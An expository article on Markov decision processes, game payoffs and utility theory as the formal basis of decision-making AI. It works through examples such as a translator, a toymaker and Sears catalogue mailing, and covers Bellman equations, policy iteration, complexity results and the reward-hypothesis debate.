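# Markov decision processes and game payoff functions as the formal basis of decision-making AI

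## The parts of a sequential decision problem and of a game

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of one agent that acts repeatedly in a changing world and receives a numerical reward after each action. A game is a mathematical model of several agents whose choices together determine what each of them receives. A player's payoff function assigns that player a number for each combination of everyone's choices. Economists and mathematicians developed both models in the mid-twentieth century. AI researchers later adopted them as their working definition of a good decision, by which a system decides well if it collects a high total reward on average. The same definitions are now used to choose which customers receive a catalogue, to play Go and to train language models.

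### One agent

Take a freelance translator who wakes each morning either rested or tired, and who then decides whether to work or to take the day off. "Rested" and "tired" are the *states*; "work" and "rest" are the *actions*. Suppose the numbers are these, with the day's pay as the reward:

| State today | Action | Reward | Chance of being rested tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Work | 10 | 0.5 |
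| Rested | Rest | 0 | 1 |
| Tired | Work | 4 | 0 |
| Tired | Rest | 0 | 1 |

The third column gives the *reward function* R(s,a), and the fourth gives the *transition probabilities*. P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. For example, P(tired | rested, work) is 0.5.

The table assumes, without stating it, that tomorrow's state depends only on today's state and action. This is the *Markov property*. A real translator who had worked through nine tired days might need more than one day off to recover, which the table cannot represent. Modellers usually fix this by enlarging the state, for instance to "tired for the ninth day running", until it includes everything from the past that still affects what happens next. Whether a process has the Markov property therefore depends partly on the world and partly on how much the modeller includes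 in the state.

She also has to weigh money now against money later. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets this trade-off by multiplying a reward that arrives t days from now by γ^t. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, if she works, rests and works again, and is rested on both working days, the first three days contribute 10 + 0.9·0 + 0.81·10 = 18.1 to the return.

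A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the action for every state, or the probability of each action. Two states and two actions allow four policies that never randomise. The *value function* V gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For a model this small, finding it takes only a little algebra. If she never takes a day off, then once tired she stays tired and earns 4 a day for ever, so V(tired) = 4 + 0.9·V(tired) = 40. From the rested state, V(rested) = 10 + 0.9·(0.5·V(rested) + 0.5·40), or about 50.9. If she instead rests whenever she is tired and works otherwise, the same method gives about 69.0 from the rested state and 62.1 from the tired one. The second policy is better from both states, and the two remaining policies do much worse.

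That ranking depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.5 the two policies tie, both with values of 16 and 8. Below 0.5 she does better never to rest, because the good days that a day off would bring come too late to count for much.

A reward may come only after several steps. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a corridor of three cells in which each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The only reward is 1, for entering the right-hand cell. With γ = 0.9, the middle cell has a value of 0.976 and the left-hand cell 0.857, although a step from the left-hand cell never earns a reward directly. Because each cell's value includes the rewards expected later, an agent that knows the values can act well by looking one step ahead.

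With one agent, at least one best policy involves no randomness. Listing every policy quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows, so practical methods instead use the mathematician Richard Bellman's equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of its successors. Finding a best policy is called *planning* if the agent knows the transition probabilities and rewards, and *reinforcement learning* if it must discover them by acting and observing the results.

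### Several agents

Strip out time and add a second decision-maker, and what remains is a one-shot game. Two shops sell the same goods. Each can keep its price up (cooperate) or undercut the other (defect), and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. In each cell the row shop's payoff comes first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

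This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the table specifies it completely. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game using only a finite set of players, a finite set of *pure strategies* for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a real number to every combination of strategies.

Game theorists sort games by how the players' payoffs relate. In a *zero-sum* game, the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss. A standard example is matching pennies, in which two people each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In a *common-payoff* game, every player receives the same payoff. For example, two friends who can't contact each other in a city must each pick one of two cafés, and both get 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. *General-sum* games have no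 restriction on payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma is one, since the shops both benefit from high prices but each has an incentive to undercut the other.

Players with a common payoff have no conflict of interest, but they still have to coordinate. A planner who controlled both friends could send them to either café, but two friends who choose separately can each make a sensible choice and still miss each other. For this reason, Garrido-Merchán warns against treating a common-payoff game as one big MDP over joint actions. The reduction gives the right best value but doesn't specify which of several equally good joint actions each player will aim for.

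In a game, a player's best choice can depend on what the others do. Nash proposed looking for a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, now called a *Nash equilibrium*. Comparing payoffs is enough to check for one. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the column shop cooperates, the row shop gets 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If the column shop defects, the row shop gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, and the game is symmetric, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each shop gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated, so an equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome.

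In matching pennies the same check fails in every cell, because whoever has just lost would rather have shown the other side. An equilibrium requires *mixed strategies*, which assign a probability to each pure strategy, and payoffs become averages. If the second player shows heads 60% of the time, the first can always show heads and win 0.2 a round on average. The first player has nothing to exploit only when the second shows heads 50% of the time. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the single equilibrium has both players mixing evenly, for an average payoff of zero. A player facing an opponent therefore sometimes needs to randomize, which a single agent in an MDP never needs to do.

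Every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Nash first proved this in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), and his 1951 paper contains the neater proof given here. For any combination of mixed strategies, let φₐ be what a player would gain by switching to pure strategy a, or zero if the switch would not raise the player's payoff. To shift each player towards the strategies that would bring a gain, the proof replaces each probability pₐ with (pₐ + φₐ)/(1 + Σφ), where Σφ is the sum of the gains over all that player's pure strategies. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged. In that combination, as in any other, each player uses at least one pure strategy that does no better than the player's own average. Its φ is zero, so its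 probability would shrink if any other φ were positive. Since the probabilities don't change, every φ must be zero, which means that no player can gain by switching and the combination is an equilibrium.

The proof establishes that an equilibrium exists. It does not determine which one to choose when there are several, and it gives no reason to think that players who learn by trial and error will reach one. Garrido-Merchán argues that a Nash equilibrium is a sound test of whether a set of policies is consistent, but generally a poor target for a learning algorithm. This difficulty disappears with a single player, because there are no other strategies to hold fixed. A strategy the player cannot gain by deviating from is then the best available, so an equilibrium of a one-player game that unfolds over time is an optimal policy of an MDP.

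### Why payoffs are numbers

Nothing so far has justified writing a person's interests as numbers. Rewards of 10 and 4 make sense as amounts of pay, but the models average rewards over chance events, and averages are meaningless if the numbers only record a ranking. Suppose we know only that someone prefers C to B and B to A. We could score A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2, or as 0, 1 and 100. A coin flip between A and C averages 1 under the first scoring, the same as B, but 50 under the second, so only the second ranks the coin flip above getting B for certain.

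The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, published in 1944. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
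- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

Their theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number (its *utility*) such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function represents the person's preferences, but the person need not have these numbers in mind or calculate with them.

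The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a holiday example to show how utilities come from preferences. Someone ranks Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4. Both scales are correct because the zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The preferences determine everything else.

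One consequence of this freedom is that different people's utilities can't be compared. Two travellers may have identical preferences over the three cities, even though one loves Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad. Nash held that payoffs should be in utility units, with no need to assume that these are comparable between players. If we double the second player's payoffs in matching pennies, the two players' payoffs no longer sum to zero, but the equilibrium is the same because neither player's preferences have changed.

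When rewards arrive over time, moving the zero point can change the best policy. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward in the translator's table raises every value by 10 and leaves the best policy unchanged. But if she could also retire, ending the process with nothing further to gain or lose, the zero point would matter. Under the original rewards, she should never retire. If 8 were subtracted from every reward, her best plan would be to retire on the first tired morning, because retiring would spare her a daily loss. The subtraction lowers the value of long careers more than that of short ones, so it changes her preferences over whole careers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers utilities of complete outcomes, but it does not establish whether such a utility can always be broken up into step-by-step rewards.

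The axioms are open to dispute. Transitivity has the best defence: someone who would swap A for B and B for C, and would then pay a little to swap C back for A, ends up where they started with less money. Continuity implies that people would accept a small enough risk of death to gain ten dollars. This sounds absurd, but people take such a risk when they cross a busy road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The best-known violation is of independence, in a choice that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which uses 100 tickets, many people prefer a sure $2400 to a gamble that pays $2500 on 33 tickets, $2400 on 66 and nothing on one. The same people often prefer $2500 on 33 tickets to $2400 on 34. Yet the second pair is the first with the $2400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets in both options. Taking the utility of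 nothing as zero, the first preference requires 0.34·u($2400) to exceed 0.33·u($2500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Philosophers still argue over whether people should change their preferences or the axiom should be dropped. A designer can build a machine to obey the axioms, but the dispute matters when the machine has to work out a person's utilities from that person's choices.

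### From economics to the standard model of AI

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games without coalitions dealt with two-person zero-sum games, and Nash extended it to any number of players and any payoffs. Separately, *An Introduction to the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1953) set out a theory of processes that run in stages, where the results of earlier operations can guide later ones. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) described the typical problem as a system with state variables and a person who must make decisions at certain times, as the translator does. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) combined games with decisions in stages by introducing games that move from state to state depending on what the players do. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game.

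AI researchers inherited these formal models. According to *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), the young field needed a notion of intelligence to build on. Some early work tried to imitate human thinking, but the field settled on rationality in the economists' sense. The algorithms from economics and operations research typically handled up to about a million states. Reinforcement learning applied the same formulation to backgammon, which has about 10^19 positions, and to Go, which has about 10^170.

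Russell calls this arrangement the *standard model*, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." A route-finder receives a cost function and a destination and looks for the lowest-cost path. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor and learns a policy with a high expected return. In both cases people fix the objective before the machine starts, and the machine optimises it. Russell stresses that other fields use the same model. Control theorists minimise cost functions, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

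Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives numbers from a person's preferences, so the numbers necessarily match what that person prefers. The standard model reverses this order. An engineer writes the numbers first, and the machine then behaves as though they were its preferences, whether or not they match what anyone wanted. This is harmless in Go, because the rules define winning. In Russell's example of recommending a medical treatment, the preferences of the patient, the family and the hospital are not known at the outset, so a fixed reward function amounts to a guess about them. Russell concludes that the standard model is a mistake and proposes replacing it with machines that are uncertain about the objective and learn about it from people.

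The models therefore differ in three ways: the number of players, whether they can see the state, and who knows the reward. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an agent may get only noisy signals about the state. When several players share one payoff and each sees only its own signals, the model is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and an assistance game is played by a person who knows the reward and a machine that does not. The table gives each model in its basic form.

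| Model | Players | Is the state visible? | Who knows the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One | Yes | The agent, in advance or by receiving rewards as it acts |
| POMDP | One | No, only signals about it | The agent |
| One-shot game | Two or more | There is no changing state | Every player |
| Stochastic game | Two or more | Yes | Every player |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more, with a common payoff | No, each player sees only its own signals | Every player |
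| Inverse reinforcement learning | One, watched by an observer | Yes | The agent; the observer infers it |
| Assistance game | A person and a machine, with a common payoff | Yes, apart from the reward | Only the person |

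## One decision maker: choosing which customers to send a catalogue

In the 1950s the American retailer Sears, Roebuck ran a large mail-order business and had to keep deciding which past customers to send a catalogue. Each catalogue could affect orders in later seasons, so it was not enough to check whether the expected profit from a customer's next order exceeded the cost of printing and postage. A customer who ordered nothing from the spring catalogue might still be more likely to order in the autumn because they had received it, and might switch to a competitor after hearing nothing for a year.

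Ronald Howard, then a doctoral student, modelled the problem as an MDP and described the work two decades later in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* (1978). The model had about 50 states, and each customer made one transition a season. The reward for a transition was the marginal profit from it minus the cost of the catalogues mailed. The transition probabilities came from special runs of Sears's Addressograph system, which kept customer records on metal plates. Howard thought the study would not have been feasible without that system.

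The best policy under the model differed from the one Sears had been using. It also differed from the policy with the highest expected immediate return, because it gave up some immediate profit for better transitions later. Howard predicted that it would raise the profitability of the catalogue operation by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. Sears confirmed the policy in a trial on its "test index", a selected set of customers whose purchases it monitored very closely. When Sears later applied the policy to all its customers, the results were also close to the predictions. This account is Howard's own recollection, and no published figures support it. The work was proprietary, and by 1978 he supposed that the data had been in company archives for 20 years.

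### The Bellman equation

With 50 states and two actions in each, there are 2^50 policies that never randomise, or about a thousand trillion, which is too many to compare one by one. Splitting the return into the first reward and everything that comes after it avoids the need to do so.

Suppose the agent is in state s and takes action a. It receives R(s,a) and moves to some state s'. By the Markov property, the problem it now faces is the same as if it had started in s', whatever happened before. The most it can expect from there on is V\*(s'), the value of s' under the best policy. So the expected return from taking a first can be no higher than

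R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V\*(s'),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The agent reaches that limit by acting as well as possible from s' onwards. All that remains is to choose the first action with the highest limit, which gives the *Bellman optimality equation*:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V\*(s') ].

Each state has one such equation, and a policy that picks a maximising action in each state is optimal. The values of the translator's best policy in the previous section, about 69.0 when she is rested and 62.1 when she is tired, satisfy these equations. If she is tired, resting is worth 0 + 0.9·69.0 = 62.1 and working is worth 4 + 0.9·62.1 = 59.9, so the larger value is 62.1. If she is rested, working is worth 69.0 and resting is worth 62.1, so the larger value is 69.0.

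A solution is harder to find than to check because the maximum over actions makes the equations nonlinear. For a fixed policy, the equations are linear and a computer can solve them by elimination. There are three classical methods for handling the nonlinear case.

### Value iteration

Howard found the Sears policy by *value iteration*, which starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly uses the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to compute the next guess. If the translator starts with zeros, the first round gives 10 for rested and 4 for tired. These are the best she can do with one day left, when she has no reason to save her strength. In the second round, resting when tired is worth 0.9·10 = 9 and working is worth 4 + 0.9·4 = 7.6, so with two days left she should rest when tired. The values are now 16.3 for rested and 9 for tired, and each further round adds a day to the horizon.

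She has the right policy after two rounds, although the values are still far from 69.0 and 62.1. They eventually converge to these numbers, and much of the theory of reinforcement learning depends on the reason they do.

Suppose we run one round from each of two guesses, V and W, whose largest difference at any state is D. For a given state and action, the reward is the same in both calculations, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. This leaves γ times an average of the differences at the next states. An average can't exceed the largest difference, so each action's score differs by at most γD between the two calculations, and so does the highest score. One round therefore shrinks the largest difference to at most γ times what it was. Mathematicians call an operation with this property a *contraction*.

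Now let W be the true values V\*, which a round leaves unchanged. After k rounds the error is at most γ^k times the initial error. The translator starts with an error of 69 and has γ = 0.9, so 41 rounds are enough to guarantee values within 1 of the true ones. The argument also shows that the Bellman equation has only one solution. If there were two, a round would have to bring them closer together, but a round leaves every solution unchanged.

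The guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, reducing the error by the same proportion takes about a hundred times as many rounds as at 0.9. Howard ran his calculations on vacuum-tube computers, and each run was slow, though still economical. This led him to suspect that he could go directly to the best policy. After about six months' work under his adviser, he had a method, *policy iteration*. Bellman had already published a similar idea in 1957. Howard says he did not know of it at the time, although his adviser may have.

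### The toymaker

Because the Sears work was proprietary, Howard couldn't use it to explain the method. In *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, Howard (1960) used invented examples instead, among them a toymaker. The toymaker's current toy is either a success or a failure. With a success on the market, he can spend money on advertising to keep it popular. With a failure, he can spend money on research to find a better toy. Solutions that MIT published for its 2015 course on dynamic programming work through the same numbers:

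| Current toy | Action | Reward | Chance of a success next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Don't advertise | 6 | 0.5 |
| Success | Advertise | 4 | 0.8 |
| Failure | No research | −3 | 0.4 |
| Failure | Research | −5 | 0.7 |

A toymaker who looks only at the current period will never spend anything, because 6 is better than 4 and −3 is better than −5.

Howard judged policies here by the average reward per period over an unlimited future, which he called the *gain*, g. There is no discount factor, so total reward grows without limit and the values have to take a different form. Over a long run of n periods, the expected total from state s is roughly n·g + h(s). The first part is the same wherever the toymaker starts. The second, the *relative value* h(s), is the head start that he gets from starting in s. Putting this expression into the equation for a fixed policy, with n periods left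 on one side and n − 1 on the other, leaves

g + h(s) = R(s,π(s)) + Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) h(s').

Only differences between relative values matter, so one of them can be set to zero.

Policy iteration begins with any policy, here the one that never spends. Write h for the relative value of having a success and set the relative value of a failure to 0. The two equations are

g + h = 6 + 0.5h and g = −3 + 0.4h.

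Their solution is h = 10 and g = 1. The toymaker earns 1 per period on average, and having a successful toy rather than a failed one is worth 10 to him in the long run.

The next step uses these relative values to compare the actions in each state:

- With a success, not advertising scores 6 + 0.5·10 = 11, and advertising scores 4 + 0.8·10 = 12.
- With a failure, no research scores −3 + 0.4·10 = 1, and research scores −5 + 0.7·10 = 2.

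Spending 2 raises the chance of a success by 0.3, which is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the toymaker should advertise and do research. Solving the equations for this new policy, g + h = 4 + 0.8h and g = −5 + 0.7h, gives h = 10 again and g = 2. Since the relative values are the same as before, no action changes and the method stops. One round of improvement has doubled the gain from 1 to 2. Advertising alone would give a gain of 5/3, and research alone would give 17/12.

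The gain rose by exactly 1 because the new action scored 1 more than the old one in both states. Over a long run under the new policy, the relative values that the toymaker picks up and loses by moving between states cancel out, so the change in gain is the average of these improvements, weighted by how often he is in each state. That average can't be negative, since the method only changes an action for a better one. There are finitely many policies, so the method eventually stops at a best policy.

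Value iteration reaches the same answer less directly. Starting from zero, the values for success and failure become 6 and −3, then 8.2 and −1.7, then 10.22 and 0.23. They never converge, but their increases approach 2 per round and the difference between them approaches 10.

With discounting, policy iteration works in the same way on ordinary values. At γ = 0.9, the policy that never spends has values of 15.49 and 5.60, and a single improvement raises them to the best possible values, 22.20 and 12.31. Each round does at least as well as a round of value iteration from the same starting values. The online course notes RL Theory prove that the error therefore shrinks by at least the factor γ each round. As with the translator, heavier discounting can change which policy is best. When γ is below about 0.69, the toymaker does better by never spending.

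### The linear program

The third method hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. A *linear program* asks for the lowest (or highest) value of a linear expression, subject to linear inequalities. For the toymaker with γ = 0.9, write V₁ for the value of having a success and V₂ for the value of having a failure. The program is to minimise V₁ + V₂ subject to

- V₁ ≥ 6 + 0.9(0.5V₁ + 0.5V₂)
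- V₁ ≥ 4 + 0.9(0.8V₁ + 0.2V₂)
- V₂ ≥ −3 + 0.9(0.4V₁ + 0.6V₂)
- V₂ ≥ −5 + 0.9(0.7V₁ + 0.3V₂)

This replaces each maximum in the Bellman equation with one inequality per action. If a set of values meets all the inequalities, each round of value iteration can only lower them or leave them unchanged. Repeated rounds converge to V\*, so the original values must be at least as large as V\* in every state. V\* itself meets the inequalities, so minimising the sum finds it. The answer is again 22.20 and 12.31. At these values, the inequalities for advertising and research hold with equality, which identifies the best policy.

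### How hard it is to solve an MDP

A modern computer can easily solve an MDP with 50 states, but theorists ask how the work grows with the size of the problem. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, proved that finding an optimal policy is *P-complete*. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P translates easily into it. MDPs are therefore tractable, but using a huge number of processors probably won't solve them dramatically faster. If it did, the same would be true of every problem in P, and few theorists believe that. The difficulty comes from chance, since Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the work does divide well among processors when each action has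 only one possible outcome.

The length of the input includes the digits of the rewards and probabilities. The mathematician Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older polynomial bounds for linear programming grow with those digits: when the numbers take more bits to write down, the ellipsoid method needs more arithmetic operations, and each one takes longer. The number of operations in a *strongly polynomial* algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints, which for an MDP means the number of states and actions.

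Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial if the discount factor γ is fixed in advance. But his bound grows a little faster than 1/(1−γ), so it is enormous for a very patient agent, whose γ is close to 1. For example, a γ of 1 − 2^(−100) takes only about a hundred binary digits to write down, but it makes 1/(1−γ) equal to 2^100.

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, built a family of MDPs with no randomness and at most two actions per state, on which policy iteration takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of states. Some states stand for binary digits, so certain policies encode binary numbers, and policy iteration passes through these policies in counting order. With d digits there are about 2^d numbers to pass through, and each step takes at least one round. The discount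 factor is extremely close to 1, so the result does not contradict Ye's earlier bound. Earlier researchers had found exponential cases, but those relied on random transitions.

The trouble arises because policy iteration changes every state's action at the same time, and judges each change to be an improvement using only the old policy's values. *Dantzig's rule*, which comes from the simplex method for linear programs, changes only the action with the largest improvement and then recomputes all the values. On MDPs without chance, it is strongly polynomial whatever the discount factor. In practice, though, policy iteration usually stops after surprisingly few rounds.

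*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists several AI-driven results, including a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. Every discounted MDP is a linear program with one variable per state and one inequality for each pair of a state and an action. The algorithm therefore solves them in strongly polynomial time for any discount factor, whether or not transitions are random, which Ye's result had left open.

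Large problems remain hard because these bounds are all polynomials in the number of *states*, which is usually enormous. Each state is a combination of variable values. If 13 variables describe a customer and each takes ten levels, there are ten trillion states, and a fourteenth variable would multiply that number by ten. Bellman called this the *curse of dimensionality*. Go has 10^170 positions, so even an algorithm that spent one operation on each could never finish, and its answer would be too large to store. Problems of this size have to be solved without treating states one at a time, either by merging similar states or by fitting a formula (nowadays usually a neural network) that estimates the values of states the agent has never visited. Both methods are approximations, and the guarantees above don't carry over to the original problem.

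### When the numbers have to come from data

In 1978 Howard knew of only one significant application of MDPs besides Sears, a proprietary one in metals futures. He thought the obstacle was unfamiliarity rather than computation, because the people with the problems didn't know the models and the people who knew the models seldom met practical problems. In an addendum written more than two decades later he was more hopeful, since a modern database could immediately produce the transition probabilities that had taken so much labour at Sears. *Has dynamic programming improved decision making? (2018)* is less encouraging, contrasting the method's revolutionary influence on economics, engineering and AI with how few real applications have improved anyone's decisions.

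Catalogue mailing is one of the few cases with a published experiment. In *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006) worked with a women's clothing firm that had records on 1.73 million customers. The firm made a mailing decision every two to three weeks. The actions were to mail or not to mail, and the reward was the profit on the customer's orders in that period, less the mailing cost.

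Thirteen variables described each customer, including the time since the last purchase, the number and size of past orders, and how many catalogues the customer had lately received. To reduce these to a manageable list of states, the researchers roughly estimated the future profit from each customer under the firm's existing policy. They then repeatedly split the group of customers with the most variation in that estimate in two, until they had 500 states for customers who had bought something in the past three years and another 500 for the rest. For each state and action, they used the average profit in the records as the reward and the observed frequencies of moves between states as the transition probabilities. They then used policy iteration to find an optimal policy for this model.

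The best policy depended heavily on the discount factor. With money discounted at 15% a month, the best policy mailed to 21% of active customers in an average period. At 0.87% a month, or 10% a year, it mailed to 76%. Under its own policy, the firm mailed to 59%.

Unlike the toymaker's numbers, these are estimates, so some actions look better in the records than they are, purely by luck, and a method that searches for the highest value will tend to choose them. At a 3% monthly rate, a policy computed from 100,000 customers had an estimated value of $78.31 per customer, and one computed from 1.6 million had an estimated value of $74.14. The smaller sample appeared to give the better policy. When Simester and colleagues corrected for the errors and re-evaluated both policies on customers whose records had not been used to compute them, the figures fell to $67.76 and $71.16, which put the large-sample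 policy ahead. Both were still well above the $55.25 for the firm's own policy.

They then ran a field test on 60,000 customers over six months and 12 mailing dates. They divided the customers into three groups by estimated value and randomly assigned those in each group to the new policy or the firm's usual one. For lack of time, they used the policy from the smaller sample. The table shows the percentage difference between the new policy and the usual one. Total profit is the profit from the six months plus the model's estimate of what the customers would be worth afterwards.

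| | Low-value customers | Moderate-value customers | High-value customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month profit, predicted | −56 | −2 | 0 |
| Six-month profit, observed | −96 | 0 | −26 |
| Total profit, predicted | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Total profit, observed | 7 | 10 | −16 |

Simester and colleagues found the first two groups reassuring. The new policy sent low-value customers more catalogues, which cost money at first but, by the model's estimate, left those customers more valuable at the end. But the firm earned no more from any of the three groups during the test than it would have under its usual policy. The gains of 7% and 10% consist of future profits that the model forecast and nobody later measured. Six months is a short time to judge a policy designed to pay off later, so the test doesn't count heavily against the model for these customers. The test supports the model less strongly than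 the totals suggest, but it is still better evidence than the Sears study because it had a randomised control group and the researchers published the failures along with the successes.

The new policy sent high-value customers fewer catalogues, and the lost sales outweighed the savings. The cause was that the firm's records held very little evidence of what these customers would do without a catalogue, so the model's estimate was mostly noise. The firm had mailed to them more than 85% of the time, and almost all the exceptions fell on just nine of 108 mailing dates. Results improved towards the end of the test. In the last four weeks, the firm sent high-value customers under the new policy 20% fewer catalogues than it sent the control group and earned over 2% more from them before mailing costs. The firm was keen to adopt the new policy for its less valuable customers and kept its old one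 for the best.

Customers may also notice a change in policy. If they come to expect fewer catalogues, they may behave differently from past customers in the same state, and the old transition probabilities will be wrong. In 1998, Füsun Gönül and Mengze Shi tried to deal with this by modelling customers as decision-makers who anticipate the firm's mailings, which turns the MDP into a game. Their model predicted a 16% rise in profit for a retailer of durable goods, but the computation became very difficult with more than two state variables.

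Simester and colleagues first estimated the rewards and transition probabilities and then solved the resulting model. Reinforcement learning can skip the model. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a running estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, which is the quantity inside the brackets of the Bellman equation. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in s', it makes the update

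Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over a' of Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ],

where the step size α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the translator currently puts the value of working while rested at 60 and the best she can do when tired at 50. She works, earns 10 and wakes up tired. This one experience suggests a value of 10 + 0.9·50 = 55, so with α = 0.1 she lowers her estimate from 60 to 59.5. She never needs to know that the chance of waking up tired was 0.5, because over many days the bad mornings and the good ones enter her estimates in the right proportion. In a finite MDP the estimates converge to the true values if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. For the clothing firm, that would have meant deliberately leaving some of its best customers off the mailing list.

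## Goals that a reward function can and cannot express

Sears and the clothing firm both wanted profit, which fits an MDP without adjustment because it is a number each season and adds up over time. Other goals don't come in that form. A taxi company wants its cars to be safe, punctual and cheap to run, and a canteen manager may want lunch and dinner to differ. Researchers disagree about whether a designer can always turn such goals into a reward function.

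### Two hypotheses about reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that a reward function can express any goal. His *reward hypothesis*, which Taha quotes in full in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that we can understand "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as the attempt to maximise, on average, "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. If the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is largely the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

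The best argument for the reward hypothesis starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If someone's preferences over whole histories satisfy the theorem's four axioms, some utility function represents those preferences. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that a designer can then divide this utility into rewards for each step. Each reward is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened, whereas the reward function in an MDP depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call the MDP kind a *Markov reward*, and most of the dispute is about what Markov rewards can express.

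*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the bolder claim that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Sutton's original hypothesis concerns which goals rewards can express, whereas this one concerns which abilities an agent would develop while pursuing a reward. Whether a trained system actually pursues its reward is a separate question. Silver and colleagues argue that even a simple goal requires many abilities in a rich environment. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. The main evidence is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose reward in Go was 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them,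 but AlphaZero learned them all together from that one signal. Go is far simpler than a forest, though, and Silver and colleagues present the extension to general intelligence as a conjecture.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that agents need a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. They gave the example of animals, for which the relative value of food and water changes with hunger and thirst. This example is weak because an MDP can include hunger and thirst in its states. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), who also criticize scalar reward, concede this in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*.

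A better argument is that weighted sums, which Silver and colleagues had suggested as a way to combine objectives, cannot express some preferences for balance. Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced ride always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5. No choice of weights makes the balanced ride the best option, although many passengers would choose it.

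This rules out weighted sums but not scalars. A passenger who judges a ride by the lower of its two scores assigns ordinary scalar utilities, 4 to the balanced ride and 0 to the others. The designer can't award these utilities as separate points for speed and comfort during the ride, but could award them at the end if the state included running totals. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with *lexicographic* preferences, in which no amount of one thing makes up for any loss of another, because no scalar can represent them.

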